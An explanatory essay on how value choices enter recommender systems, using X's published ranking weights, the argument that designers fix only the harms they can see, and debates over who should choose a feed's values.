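# Whose values get built into recommender systems: who identifies harms, and who should choose

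## What a recommender system is and where value choices enter it

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person from a set too large to look through. Recommenders fill social media feeds, queue the next video or song, arrange the products on an online shop's front page and pick the stories in a news app. Modern recommenders grew out of the collaborative filtering systems of the 1990s, which suggested to each person what people with similar tastes had liked. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually works without a query. This is useful because, as Stray, Halevy and colleagues point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2023), nobody can search for news they do not yet know has happened.

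The order of a feed can affect users' political views. Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues compared X's algorithmic feed with a chronological one in an experiment summarised by Nature Asia (2026). Users assigned to the algorithmic feed were more active on the platform and adopted more conservative policy priorities. Switching users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had little effect on their views.

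Any rule that ranks one item above another favours something, whether or not anyone meant it to. Stray, Halevy and colleagues, a group of 22 from universities, non-profits and companies such as Meta, Google and Spotify, define values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". They list 32 values relevant to recommenders, including privacy, entertainment, accuracy and environmental sustainability. No ranking can serve all of these at once, so somebody has to choose among them, usually a designer, meaning any of the engineers, researchers, managers and owners who decide what a recommender should do.

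### From thousands of candidates to one feed

Most large recommenders follow roughly the same sequence of steps, and X (formerly Twitter) is currently the easiest to inspect. In August 2026 the company published much more of the code behind its "For You" feed, including the weights it gives different signals, according to a TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The fullest walk-through is a blog post, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author traced the code with AI help.

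The software cannot examine every post each time someone opens the app, so it first gathers candidate posts. X collects a few thousand, some from accounts the user follows and some that a model retrieves from other accounts because they resemble posts the user has responded to before.

Next, a model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely the user is to like each candidate, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, mute its author, report it and so on. X's model makes about sixty such predictions per post, none of which is about whether the post is good or even relevant.

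The software then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. The total is the ranking score, the number that decides an item's place:

ranking score = (weight 1 × prediction 1) + (weight 2 × prediction 2) + …

After computing the sum, X lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author and of posts from strangers. It then keeps the top 50 and runs checks that can hide a post behind a warning or drop it. About 35 posts reach the screen.

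The last step is to test each change to the system before making it permanent. Designers show the changed version to a random share of users, leave the rest on the old version, and compare the two groups on some measure. If the measure improves, they release the change to everyone.

### A worked example

In an invented example, the model predicts how one user will respond to two posts. It gives post A a 0.10 chance of a click and a 0.02 chance of a comment, and post B a 0.06 chance of a click and a 0.04 chance of a comment. A "toxicity" classifier, a model that estimates how hostile a text is, gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 0.5.

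| Scoring rule | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| click + comment | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| click + 10 × comment | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| click + 10 × comment − 0.5 × toxicity | 0.30 | 0.21 |

With equal weights, A leads. Choosing equal weights means judging that a comment is worth exactly one click, though the choice looks neutral. Since clicks are more common than comments, the ranking will mostly follow clicks.

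Raising the comment weight to 10 puts B first. Whoever chose that weight judged that getting people to talk matters more than getting them to look. One designer might pick 10 because they believe the platform is for conversation, and another because people who comment tend to come back and see more advertisements, but the feed would be the same. The exact weight matters little here, because the posts tie at a comment weight of 2 and any higher weight puts B first.

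The toxicity penalty puts A back on top. It reflects a judgement that hostility can do more harm than the conversation does good, and the penalty weight sets how much conversation is needed to offset a given amount of hostility. At a weight of 0.32, the posts would tie. The penalty also gives the people who labelled the classifier's training examples a share in the decision. If B were blunt but harmless, and written in a dialect the classifier handles badly, a fair toxicity score might be 0.1. B would then score 0.41 and rank first.

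### Where the values enter

Value choices enter mainly through the objective, the labels and the instructions given to labelers, the weights, and the measure used to approve a launch.

The objective is the set of outcomes the recommender tries to bring about. The system ignores anything the objective omits, however much users care about it. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users that shows how large the omission can be. The researchers surveyed each user on a standard scale of 19 personal values, then used the same scale to score posts in the user's "Following" feed, which holds posts from accounts the user chose, and in the algorithmic "For You" feed. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to appear in "For You" than posts that matched them. The proposed explanation is that people engage more with content they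 disagree with, and a system that optimizes for engagement responds to an angry reply by showing more posts like the one that provoked it.

A classifier learns what a concept means from labelled examples. Somebody has to tell the labellers whether sarcasm counts as hostility, or whether a slur counts when its targets use it among themselves, and the classifier then applies those answers at scale. Jigsaw, a Google unit, trained a toxicity model this way, and *The New York Times* used it to sort reader comments before human review. Such classifiers can misread remarks in ways biased by race and gender, as Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell noted in *What are you optimizing for?*, a 2020 paper on how companies build values into recommenders.

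Often the labels are just records of what users did, so nobody writes instructions, but preferences still get in. The German media research institute Leibniz-HBI argues in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that biases visible in earlier versions of X's code are now in the trained model, which learned from whatever drew likes, replies and reposts. If that is right, publishing the code exposes only some of the value choices.

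The August 2026 release exposes the weights, which Social Media Today listed, drawing on work by Business Insider reporter Truman Dickerson. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* gives one person's reading of the code as it stood in December.

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 | Weight, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Share by direct message | 5 | 5 |
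| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Block the author | −31 | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −59 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights in this table multiply one viewer's predicted chance of taking each action, not the number of people who have already taken it, so one report does not cancel 468 likes. The weights also correct for how common each action is. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 and the report subtracts about 0.023, and the two nearly cancel out. Because each weight mixes a judgement of importance with a correction for rarity, and the table alone does not separate them, it doesn't show that X's designers think a mute is worse than a block.

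Changes in the weights are easier to interpret. *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X altered its code in July 2026 to give priority to posts from mutual followers. The only change is to the weight on a predicted reply to an original post, which rises from 5 to 20 when two people follow each other. A mutual follower's post with a 0.02 chance of a reply now gets 0.40 from that term instead of 0.10, while one that the user would enjoy but not answer gains almost nothing. The designers chose to favour conversation between mutual followers rather than their posts in general.

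After Twitter first released ranking code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University observed in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that platforms often adjust their weights. Mick counts four increases in the "not interested" penalty between August and December 2026. But a weight matters only relative to the others, and the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to about 79 over that period because X raised the weight on likes faster.

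The launch measure gets less attention than the weights, but it can determine which weights are used. Suppose designers test the toxicity penalty from the worked example, and the test group sees fewer hostile posts but also writes 3% fewer comments. The company will reject the penalty if it judges changes by comments per user, but may well keep it if it judges them by users' survey answers. Test length also matters, because a two-week trial cannot detect an effect that takes a year to appear, and Stray, Halevy and colleagues say that current recommenders have difficulty with long-term outcomes. In 2017 and 2018, Facebook changed several of its recommenders to favour "meaningful social interactions", an explicit stand-in for well-being. When Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell wrote in 2020, nobody had published evidence on whether well-being had improved.

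X's code shows that designers also make value choices in the steps after the sum. In January 2026 X wrote that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" and relied on its model instead. Yet the August code contains many hand-set rules. An author's second post in a feed keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, with a floor of 25%, so that no single author fills the feed. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. They also face stricter filters. Following an author switches off 26 checks, including spam classifiers tuned to catch as much as possible even if that means more false alarms. One filter exists because of Brazilian election law, so a legislature made that choice and X's engineers carried it out.

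### Who has a stake in the ranking

Stakeholders are the people and organizations with an interest in what a recommender shows. The most obvious are users, whose interests extend beyond their own feeds. For example, someone who flags a post as false has already seen it and is trying to change what other people see.

Creators and sellers depend on the ranking for an audience or a living. Attention in cultural markets tends to concentrate on a few stars, so a recommender that only follows demand can leave newcomers with nothing. In response, Spotify defined a playlist as "fair" if it includes artists at different levels of popularity. X gives newcomers a chance to appear around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. In August, authors with fewer than 1,000 followers qualified. By December, on Mick's reading, the limit was 50,000, which extended the help to authors with much larger followings.

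The operator needs to benefit from the recommender, usually by making money. Advertisers influence the order of items through the operator. For example, X can rearrange posts after ranking so that advertisements appear only beside content it classes as safe for brands.

Recommender systems also affect people who may never open the app. Some are the subjects of recommended items, such as a person named in a viral post. Others are affected by what users do after seeing a recommendation. Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell give the example of driving directions that serve the driver well but disturb residents by sending traffic through quiet neighbourhoods. Non-users leave no clicks in the data, so none of the sixty predictions can represent them.

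These interests conflict. Letting people post whatever they like serves free expression but may leave others feeling threatened. One person's values also conflict. An entertaining feed can satisfy someone tonight even though an informative one would have served them better over a year.

### Three stages, and the case of clickbait

*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov, Nixon, Adler and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) looks at cases from Facebook, Twitter, Spotify and others. It finds that concerns about a recommender led to changes in its ranking through the same three stages in each case. Clickbait, one of the first problems that designers recognized, went through all three stages.

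In the identification stage, designers notice an outcome and name it. Early recommenders often ranked items by how likely people were to click on them, which rewarded headlines that promised more than the article or video delivered. Measured by clicks, these systems looked successful until designers saw that people were opening misrepresented videos and leaving soon afterwards. The designers then worked out a definition of "clickbait".

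Operationalization turns the named concern into something a machine can measure. To detect clickbait, designers first tried simple signals. Yahoo and Facebook used dwell time (how long a person stays on a page before returning to the feed), and Facebook also compared how often people clicked a post with how often they shared it. These signals were too crude, even though clickbait is a fairly uncontroversial concept. Companies including Facebook and Flipboard then trained classifiers on examples that people had labelled as clickbait, and these worked better. Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell attribute the improvement to more human feedback and a more flexible model.

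Adjustment changes the recommender so that it shows more or less of what the classifier detects. Designers can do this in training, by making low clickbait one of the model's training goals. They can do it at launch, by measuring clickbait and favoring changes that reduce it. Or they can do it at serving time, by removing or demoting items as the software assembles the feed. The toxicity penalty in the worked example is an adjustment at serving time.

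Fixing one problem in a recommender system can create another. Moving from clicks to time spent may reduce clickbait but increase compulsive use, which is harder to measure. Something similar seems to have happened at X, which put a high weight on replies and now has posts written to attract them. According to Mick, X has added labels, assigned by its Grok model, for posts that push people to reply, share or click. A post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies. If post B in the worked example had this label, it would lose 0.40 of its 0.46 before any toxicity penalty applied. X added the labels in November 2026 with the feature switched off, and by December its software was looking them up for the top 200 candidates in each feed. Mick thinks the penalty is probably live, but he could not confirm it because one last switch is missing from the public code.

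A company writes labelling instructions or sets a penalty for a harm only after someone inside the company has named it. Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell argue that this gives the designers' own moral views an advantage.

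## The argument that designers fix the problems they can see

Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell begin by noting that companies fix their recommenders one problem at a time, often when the problem is already widespread. Each fix takes months if not years, and the largest platforms serve billions of people in millions of communities. No company will fix every problem, so which ones get fixed depends largely on which ones its staff notice.

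The three authors call identification a bottleneck. In their view it means that "only the problems most visible to system designers get addressed", which favours issues that touch the designers and their social circles. They find it "even more troubling" that the bottleneck also favours the designers' moral and ethical views. The published argument is barely longer than that. Spelled out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

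1. A company does not fix a problem in its recommender until someone identifies it.
2. The company's designers do the identifying.
3. Designers see most easily the problems that affect them and the people they know.
4. What designers count as a problem depends on their moral views.
5. Therefore the recommender comes to serve the designers' moral views better than it serves other people's.

Stray, Vendrov, Nixon, Adler and Hadfield-Menell repeated the passage unchanged in 2021. Vendrov and Nixon had also contributed to the earlier versions, but their employer had decided to withhold their names.

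Stray, Halevy and colleagues, the larger group that included platform employees, faced the same problem when they drew up their list of values, versions of which appeared between 2022 and 2024. They combined earlier lists with the results of a workshop of about 40 people. Of the 29 who described themselves in a survey beforehand, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities, and almost all lived in the United States. The organizers had expected this, so they added material from global lists of virtues, the feminist ethic of care and African philosophical traditions that stress the bonds between people. That probably made the list broader, but reading about a tradition is a weaker safeguard than including people from it, who can object to how it is summarized.

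### Not knowing about a harm, and not judging it harmful

Designers may miss a problem because they don't know that something is happening, or because they know all the facts and see nothing wrong. The argument combines these two claims, which are easy to confuse.

Many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities avoid showing images of people who have died, and Australian broadcasters often put a warning before programmes that contain such images. A photo app that brings back old pictures that drew a lot of reactions will sooner or later show a grieving user the face of a dead relative.

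Suppose first that nobody on the app's team has heard of the custom. One letter from a user might be enough to get the app changed. The team would be sorry and add a way to mark someone as deceased and hold back the pictures.

Now suppose the team knows about the custom and has read the complaints. Its members leave the feature on for everyone because they think that pictures of the dead comfort the living and that most users would miss them. The team would learn nothing new from more complaints. A different result requires giving someone else a say in the decision, through a setting that each user controls, a seat for the community when the team decides, or a law.

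Applying the wrong remedy wastes effort. Research into users' experiences will not settle a disagreement about what the living owe the dead, and a vote on the app's policies will not address a harm that nobody has thought to raise.

In practice the two failures reinforce each other, because people's values affect where they look for harm. A team that regards grief as a private matter won't include it in a user survey, and can then truthfully report that it has no evidence of harm.

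### Older ideas that support the argument

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum give a general account of how designers' attitudes get into software in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. By this definition, neither a random glitch nor a consistent difference in treatment that wrongs nobody is bias. They sort bias by origin. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the individuals who build the system. Technical bias comes from the limits and shortcuts of the design. Emergent bias appears only in use, for instance when users hold different values from those the designers assumed.

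The photo app whose team had never heard of the custom is an example of emergent bias, while a designer's moral views would introduce preexisting bias. Friedman and Nissenbaum, though, count a systematic tilt as bias only if it is unfair. The 2020 argument describes a systematic tilt towards what designers care about, but someone would still have to show that the tilt is unfair.

A company might reply that it has checks against individual blind spots, such as reviews by colleagues and tests on users, but these can fail when the whole team shares the same values. In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, the philosopher of science Sandra Harding (1993) points out that when different scientists repeat an experiment, any values that differ between them tend to show up, because the results change while the thing they are studying stays the same. Values that all the scientists share go undetected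 and remain in the findings. Similarly, colleagues on a product team will question one engineer's odd idea of what users want, but not an idea that they all hold. User tests won't expose the shared idea either, because they measure only what the team chose to measure.

Harding's answer is standpoint theory, which holds that some social positions are better starting points for asking questions than others. She argues that in a hierarchical society, the activities of the people at the top limit what they can understand about it, and that research should start from the lives of people lower down. In one of her examples, which comes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, women do most of the work of caring for bodies and homes, which frees men in ruling groups for abstract work. The better the women do this caring work, the less those men see it as work, so they don't ask who does it or why. Something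 similar may happen with the volunteers who moderate online groups, because the company's data contains little evidence of their work when they do it well.

Harding claims less for this method than her critics often suppose. She argues that research questions should come from marginalized lives, but answering them may require studying something else, such as policymakers' decisions. Starting from those lives is necessary for the most objective account, she says, but not sufficient. Researchers also don't have to belong to the group. Hegel, for example, wrote about masters and slaves but was never a slave. Similarly, users of a recommender may be the first to ask why their feeds have changed, but the company has the records that could explain it.

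The philosopher Alison Wylie (2012), in *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, defends standpoint theory as the claim that people whom a social structure oppresses may know different things from the comparatively privileged, or know some things better, because of what they typically experience and the resources they have for understanding it. This does not mean that members of an oppressed group automatically know best. Wylie doubts, in *Why Standpoint Matters*, that any advocate of the theory has held that view. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, gives reasons to reject it, one being that it cannot explain why some marginalized people sincerely accept the ideologies that oppress them. If Wylie is right, a designer from a comfortable background can learn about harms that fall on other people, but is less likely to come across them without trying.

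Hiring designers from the groups concerned is the obvious response and should help, but Táíwò, in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, gives a reason not to expect too much from it. Getting into a room where people make important decisions is a social advantage, and usually depends on earlier ones. The people worst affected by an injustice seldom get there; they are disproportionately likely to be in prison, for example. An engineer who grew up in a poor neighbourhood probably knows things the rest of the team doesn't, but she may no longer live in the conditions her old neighbours do.

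Sometimes the people affected cannot say what is wrong either. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this hermeneutical injustice. It occurs when a society lacks a concept for an important part of a group's experience because the group has had little say in shaping the society's concepts. Her best-known example is sexual harassment. Before activists in the United States coined the term in the 1970s, women who left a job because of a boss's advances had trouble explaining why, even to themselves, and employers could treat it as flirting or oversensitivity.

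Fricker's point is a problem for any company that relies on complaints to learn about harms. A reporting form lists the harms its designers could already name, so someone who feels worse after an hour of scrolling and can't say why will find no option that fits. Asking such people what is wrong may not help until they have had time to compare experiences and agree on a description.

### When the data decide

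Once someone has named a harm, operationalizing it includes a task that researchers call problem formulation. According to *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), the three main choices in this task are what to predict, which inputs to use, and which cases to cover. For example, a bank that wants creditworthy borrowers might settle for predicting who will miss a payment.

Some of these choices produce errors that ordinary tests will not reveal. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) give the example of software that uses arrests as a stand-in for crime. If the police arrest one group more often than its behaviour warrants, the model will overestimate that group's crime. It will still look accurate because the test data contain the same distortion. Harding's point about values shared by a scientific community also applies to a dataset.

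The main part of their paper describes a single project in detail. One of the two authors spent six months working as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. Its managers asked the data scientists to improve the quality of these "leads", and the meaning of quality changed as the work went on:

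- The managers and data scientists first agreed that a good lead was one that a particular dealer would finance. The task was then to match each person with the right dealer, which is close to what a recommender does.
- Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so the data scientists could not build the matching system. Dealers cared about credit scores, and CarCorp had rough scores for about a tenth of its leads. A good lead became a person with a high score.
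- Business analysts then pointed out that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances. A good lead became anyone over 500.

Many people fell between 476 and 525, a range that covers both sides of the line, and the models did little better than chance there. The company eventually halted the project.

The two main versions would have treated borrowers very differently. Matching would have given most people some chance of reaching a dealer, but it would have copied any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. The cut-off at 500 might have led dealers to consider people they used to overlook, but it would have excluded everyone below it. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is obviously fairer. They also report that nobody on the project explicitly debated the ethics. Business requirements, the available data and the cost of buying better data shaped the outcome much more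 than the practitioners' moral beliefs did.

This is evidence against the last step of the 2020 argument. If CarCorp's experience is typical, a team's moral views can have little influence on the system it builds, even when that system has serious moral consequences. The case is a single abandoned project in car finance, although Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in several other projects at the same company.

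Another possible explanation for the lack of debate is that CarCorp's staff shared an assumption too deeply to argue about it. They did disagree about what made a lead good. Some looked at the person's salary and others at whether the dealer had the desired car in stock, but they all accepted that a good lead brought the dealer business. None of their definitions included whether the loan would be good for the borrower. An observer looking for moral debate would therefore find none, even though these definitions depended heavily on a value judgement.

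### Which premises hold

The first premise, that a company can't deliberately fix a problem until someone identifies it, is close to a truism. But a company can give users tools that work even when nobody has identified the problem. Someone who keeps tapping "not interested" on X will see fewer posts of that kind without having to say what was wrong with them. Such tools help with harms that have no name yet, though mostly for the person using them.

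Companies learn of harms from complaints, journalists, courts and regulators, not only from their own designers. Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell themselves mention that Facebook got its ratings of false news from professional fact-checkers and from users who flagged posts.

The premise is more plausible as a claim about who decides which harms get addressed. Even when someone else notices a harm first, designers usually decide whether to define it, measure it and change the ranking. Facebook's users could flag false news because someone at the company had already decided to make it a reporting category. Courts and regulators are the exception, since they can force changes that designers would not have chosen.

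The third premise, about designers and their social circles, depends on how unrepresentative those circles are. Suppose 50 designers each know 20 people well, with no overlap, and hear about anything bad that a recommender does to any of those 1,000 people. If a harm affects 1% of users at random, the chance that it affects at least one person they know is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. Suppose instead that the harm is just as common overall but concentrated in places where designers have few friends, so that each person they know has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being affected. The chance that it affects at least one of them drops to 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 10%. Hiring 50 more designers with similar circles would raise it only to about 18%.

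These figures are invented, but they show that a large staff can still miss problems if everyone on it knows the same sort of people. How far this describes real companies, and how much their user research makes up for it, are empirical questions.

The premise about moral views is true, because calling something a problem is a value judgement. But the designers' advantage changes little if most users would have made the same judgement. The premise therefore can't support a complaint without survey evidence of how much designers disagree with everyone else.

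Even if all four premises hold, a company may know about a harm, agree that it is a harm, and leave it alone because fixing it would cost too much. In an interview, Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Stray himself said that ranking by engagement helps keep users over the long term and "that's why companies do it", adding that it is not universally bad for users.

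Suppose the photo app's engineers want to hold back pictures of the dead, but the chief executive refuses because the feature brings people back every day. The company already knows about the problem, and the engineers already want to fix it, but a fine or a law might change the decision. The word "designers" can hide this disagreement, since it covers both the engineers and the chief executive, even though the recommender ends up serving the chief executive's priorities.

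When designers miss a harm, the recommender keeps optimizing for its existing objective, usually some form of engagement, which need not reflect anyone's moral views. Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is often unclear, "even to system designers", what values their metrics represent. So the argument's conclusion seems too strong. Designers' moral views probably have most influence over the corrections a company makes to its recommender, and less over the commercial objective that made those corrections necessary.

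Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their claim with cases but do not try to measure it. In nearly all the cases, a company noticed a problem and acted, so the cases can't show which problems companies missed. They also don't fit the point about social circles especially well. Clickbait bothers almost everyone. Spotify's interest in lesser-known musicians helped people outside the company, but Spotify had a business reason to keep them on the platform.

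A proper test would start with a list of harms drawn up by people outside the companies. For each harm, researchers would record whom it affected, how badly, when the company received the first report and when the ranking changed. If companies acted faster on equally serious harms when those affected were like their own staff, that would be good evidence for the 2020 argument. If they acted faster on harms that threatened revenue, regardless of whom they affected, the commercial explanation would be better.

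## The view that the company should choose the values and answer for them

Someone can accept that designers mostly fix the problems they see and still want the company to keep choosing the values. On this view, the company should correct designer bias with better hiring, research and measurement, and letting anyone else choose would create worse problems.

One such problem is that outsiders do not know how the parts of a recommender interact. Suppose a public panel approves two rules, one that doubles the score of news posts and one that halves the score of posts from accounts the user does not follow. For a user who follows no news accounts, both rules apply to news posts and cancel out, so news posts rank no higher against posts from friends than before. But posts from the musicians and hobbyists this user liked to discover lose half their score. Designers could catch this by running both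 rules on past data, but people voting on each rule separately probably would not.

This is a good reason to let designers predict what a change will do, but a weaker reason to let them decide whether to make it. Knowing that a penalty will cut hostile posts by 10% and comments by 3% does not settle whether the tradeoff is worth it. A defender of the company can reply that people often work out what they value only by looking at such tradeoffs, and designers look at them every week.

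Another argument for this view is that a company can be held responsible. It has a name, officers and money, so people it harms know whom to blame and sue. If 100 randomly chosen citizens set the penalty for hostility and then disbanded, there would be nobody to dismiss if the penalty proved harmful, and the company could say it had only followed instructions.

Some harms also require action before a consultation could finish. Meta (2026) reports that in early tests its newer AI systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. At that rate, about 900,000 would get through during a six-month consultation. But hardly anyone thinks stealing passwords is acceptable, so Meta has little to consult about. Urgent cases that divide people, such as posts about a disputed election, are harder, but even then the company could act at once and let someone else review the decision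 afterwards.

Finally, a majority might vote to drop the penalty on abuse aimed at a small, unpopular group, and a company can refuse, but it can also withdraw the protection itself. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company would remove some restrictions on topics like immigration and gender, according to The Texas Tribune's *Meta to move content moderators to Texas* (2025). Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. The increase alone doesn't show that the new rules caused it. Still, people who need protection from majorities seem safer with a constitution or a statute than with a policy that one executive can rewrite.

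### Himmelreich's objections to wider participation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the demand that more people should take part in more decisions about AI. He makes five objections:

1. The demand has weak grounds, because it does not respond to a real need for legitimation.
2. It is redundant, because it overlaps with forms of governance that already exist.
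3. Participation takes a lot of time and money, which leads to injustices of its own.
4. Popular control brings new moral problems.
5. Participation is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that prompted the demand.

For recommenders, the most serious objection to a public process is probably the time it takes. X adjusts its weights so often that people with spare time would dominate any process meant to keep up.

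Himmelreich's position only partly supports the companies, though. He wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic so that they can govern AI better. His objections to letting the public set the weights don't justify leaving a company unsupervised.

*Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) responds to this kind of scepticism by arguing that eight initially plausible arguments against democratizing AI are misconceptions. To limit the burden of democratic control, the public could set a recommender's objective and leave engineers to tune the weights. The argument about legitimation depends largely on whether a private feed holds the kind of power that needs justifying. Nobody has to use X, but a feed that can shift its users' political priorities has more power than most consumer products.

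### Ranking as editorial judgement

Newspaper editors choose the front page without asking readers to vote on it, and platforms claim the same freedom. The leading U.S. case is the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large platforms could remove or demote posts, and NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, sued to block the laws.

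Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion treats a platform's selection and ordering of posts in its main feed as expression that the First Amendment protects. The lawyers Sieff, Kumar and Gossett (2024) point out in *Moody Decision Confirms First Amendment Protects Online Platforms* that the protection applies even when algorithms carry out the choices. A state therefore can't make a company rebalance its feed just because the state prefers a different mix of opinions.

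The Court did not decide whether the two laws were constitutional. All nine Justices agreed to return the cases to the lower courts for a fuller analysis, and Goldman (2024), a law professor, expected a final answer to take years. Four Justices joined Kagan's opinion in full and a fifth joined part of it. National Review reported that Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, complained that much of the opinion was "nonbinding dicta", meaning remarks that later courts need not follow. EPIC, a privacy group that had urged the Court to rule narrowly, considers the class of protected activities surprisingly small.

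In a footnote, the majority left open whether the protection covers feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online and apply no content standards of the platform's own. A company that defends its feed by saying "we just show people what they engage with" is describing such a feed, so to claim editorial judgement it has to admit that it is choosing values.

Even a secure right to choose would only limit what government may do about the company's choices, without showing that the company chooses well. Protect Democracy's *NetChoice explained* (2024) stresses that platforms can still be regulated. Platforms have been less answerable than newspapers because a 1996 law, Section 230, shields them from most liability for what users post. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court narrowed that shield. A ten-year-old girl had died after trying a choking "challenge" that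 TikTok recommended to her. The court relied on *Moody* to reason that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect the company from her mother's claims about them. Another appeals court ruled the other way in a 2025 case about Facebook's algorithm. People who want the company to choose the values and answer for them should prefer the *Anderson* approach.

### Reforms inside the company

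Hiring more varied staff is the most direct remedy for designer bias. How much it could help depends on how far designers' values differ from the public's, which surveys of practitioners have begun to measure. It also depends on whether the new staff can change decisions. A junior engineer who sees a harm that her colleagues miss can do little about it if her manager judges every launch by comments per user.

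User research reaches more people than hiring can. A company can interview users, ask a sample to keep diaries, or show people two feeds and ask which they prefer. But these methods rarely reveal harms that the designers didn't think to ask about.

Outsiders can hold the company to its published principles if they can compare those principles with the ranking. When Twitter released parts of its code in 2023, its owner, Elon Musk, presented the release as an act of transparency and a way to recruit volunteers to improve the algorithm (Robison, 2023). Readers soon found a label in the code for posts written by Musk. Twitter's engineers removed the label and said they had used it only to track statistics, but outsiders could not verify that explanation.

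### Measuring well-being

The most far-reaching reform would replace the team's intuitions with an established measure of well-being. One such measure is the WHO-5, a World Health Organization questionnaire with five statements about the past two weeks, such as "I have felt calm and relaxed". People rate each statement from 0 ("at no time") to 5 ("all of the time"). The sum of the ratings, multiplied by 4, gives a score out of 100.

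To build such a scale, researchers usually decide what they mean by well-being, write more statements than they need, and try them out on many people. They keep the statements whose answers tend to rise and fall together, which suggests that the statements reflect the same underlying condition. Then they compare the scores with outside evidence, such as clinicians' diagnoses of depression, and check that people whose lives have not changed get similar scores a few weeks later.

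A company could use the WHO-5 as its launch measure by surveying users of the old and new versions of a feed. The effects will probably be small, so it would need a lot of answers. A rule of thumb for the number needed in each group is 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)². If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the company wants to detect a difference of half a point, it needs 16 × 40², or 25,600 answers per group, which Facebook could collect easily but a local news app could not.

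The main advantage of an established scale is that its makers settled the questions before anyone knew which answers would suit the company. A team that writes its own survey can keep adjusting the wording until a profitable change looks healthy. An established scale protects against this, but someone still has to choose the scale, and scales are based on different ideas of a good life.

The WHO-5 mainly measures mood and energy. Another common measure has people place their life on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best), so each person sets their own standard. Broader indices add conditions such as health, education and civic participation, whether or not a person cares about them. These correspond roughly to three philosophical theories, on which well-being consists of feeling good, getting what one wants, or having certain things that are good for anyone. A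 feed with more war reporting could easily lower its users' mood while making them better informed citizens, in which case it would fail a test based on the WHO-5 but might pass one based on a broader index.

Averaging also involves a value choice. Suppose a change raises the scores of 99 users by one point each and lowers the score of one user, who is prone to self-harm, by 50. The average rises by 0.49, almost exactly the improvement the test above was designed to detect. A company that looks only at the average will launch the change, while one that gives priority to its worst-off users will not. Neither company will learn how the change affects non-users.

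### Meta's move from California to Texas

Meta offered its own remedy for designer bias in January 2025. Zuckerberg said in a video, transcribed by Tech Policy Press, that Meta would move its trust and safety and content moderation teams out of California and base its US content review in Texas. He thought that doing the work in places "where there is less concern about the bias of our teams" would help build trust.

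Zuckerberg referred to concern about bias, which a company can reduce without reducing the bias itself. EFF, a digital rights group, called the decision more political than practical. It argued that no population is free from bias, so people worried about Texas bias would replace those who had worried about California bias. Samuel Woolley, a propaganda researcher, told The Texas Tribune that he saw both practical and political motives. Meta did not immediately tell the newspaper how many employees would move or how the move would improve their work.

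By late 2026 automation and job cuts had changed the teams more visibly than their relocation had. In May 2026 Meta announced 8,000 job cuts, some of them in teams handling abuse and disinformation, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. By June language models had taken over half of human review requests, and Meta wanted them to handle 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*. In November employees told *The Guardian* that layoffs had left "skeleton teams", some with half or a third of their former staff, and complained that the AI tools miss nuance, especially outside English (*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, 2026).

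Meta disputes this, saying that on average the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. Meta's claim and the criticism could both be true. In a hypothetical case, 90% of reviews are in English and 10% are in other languages, and both groups start with the same error rate. If AI cuts errors by 20% in English but raises them by 50% in the others, total errors fall to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87 of their old level, which is 13% fewer mistakes.

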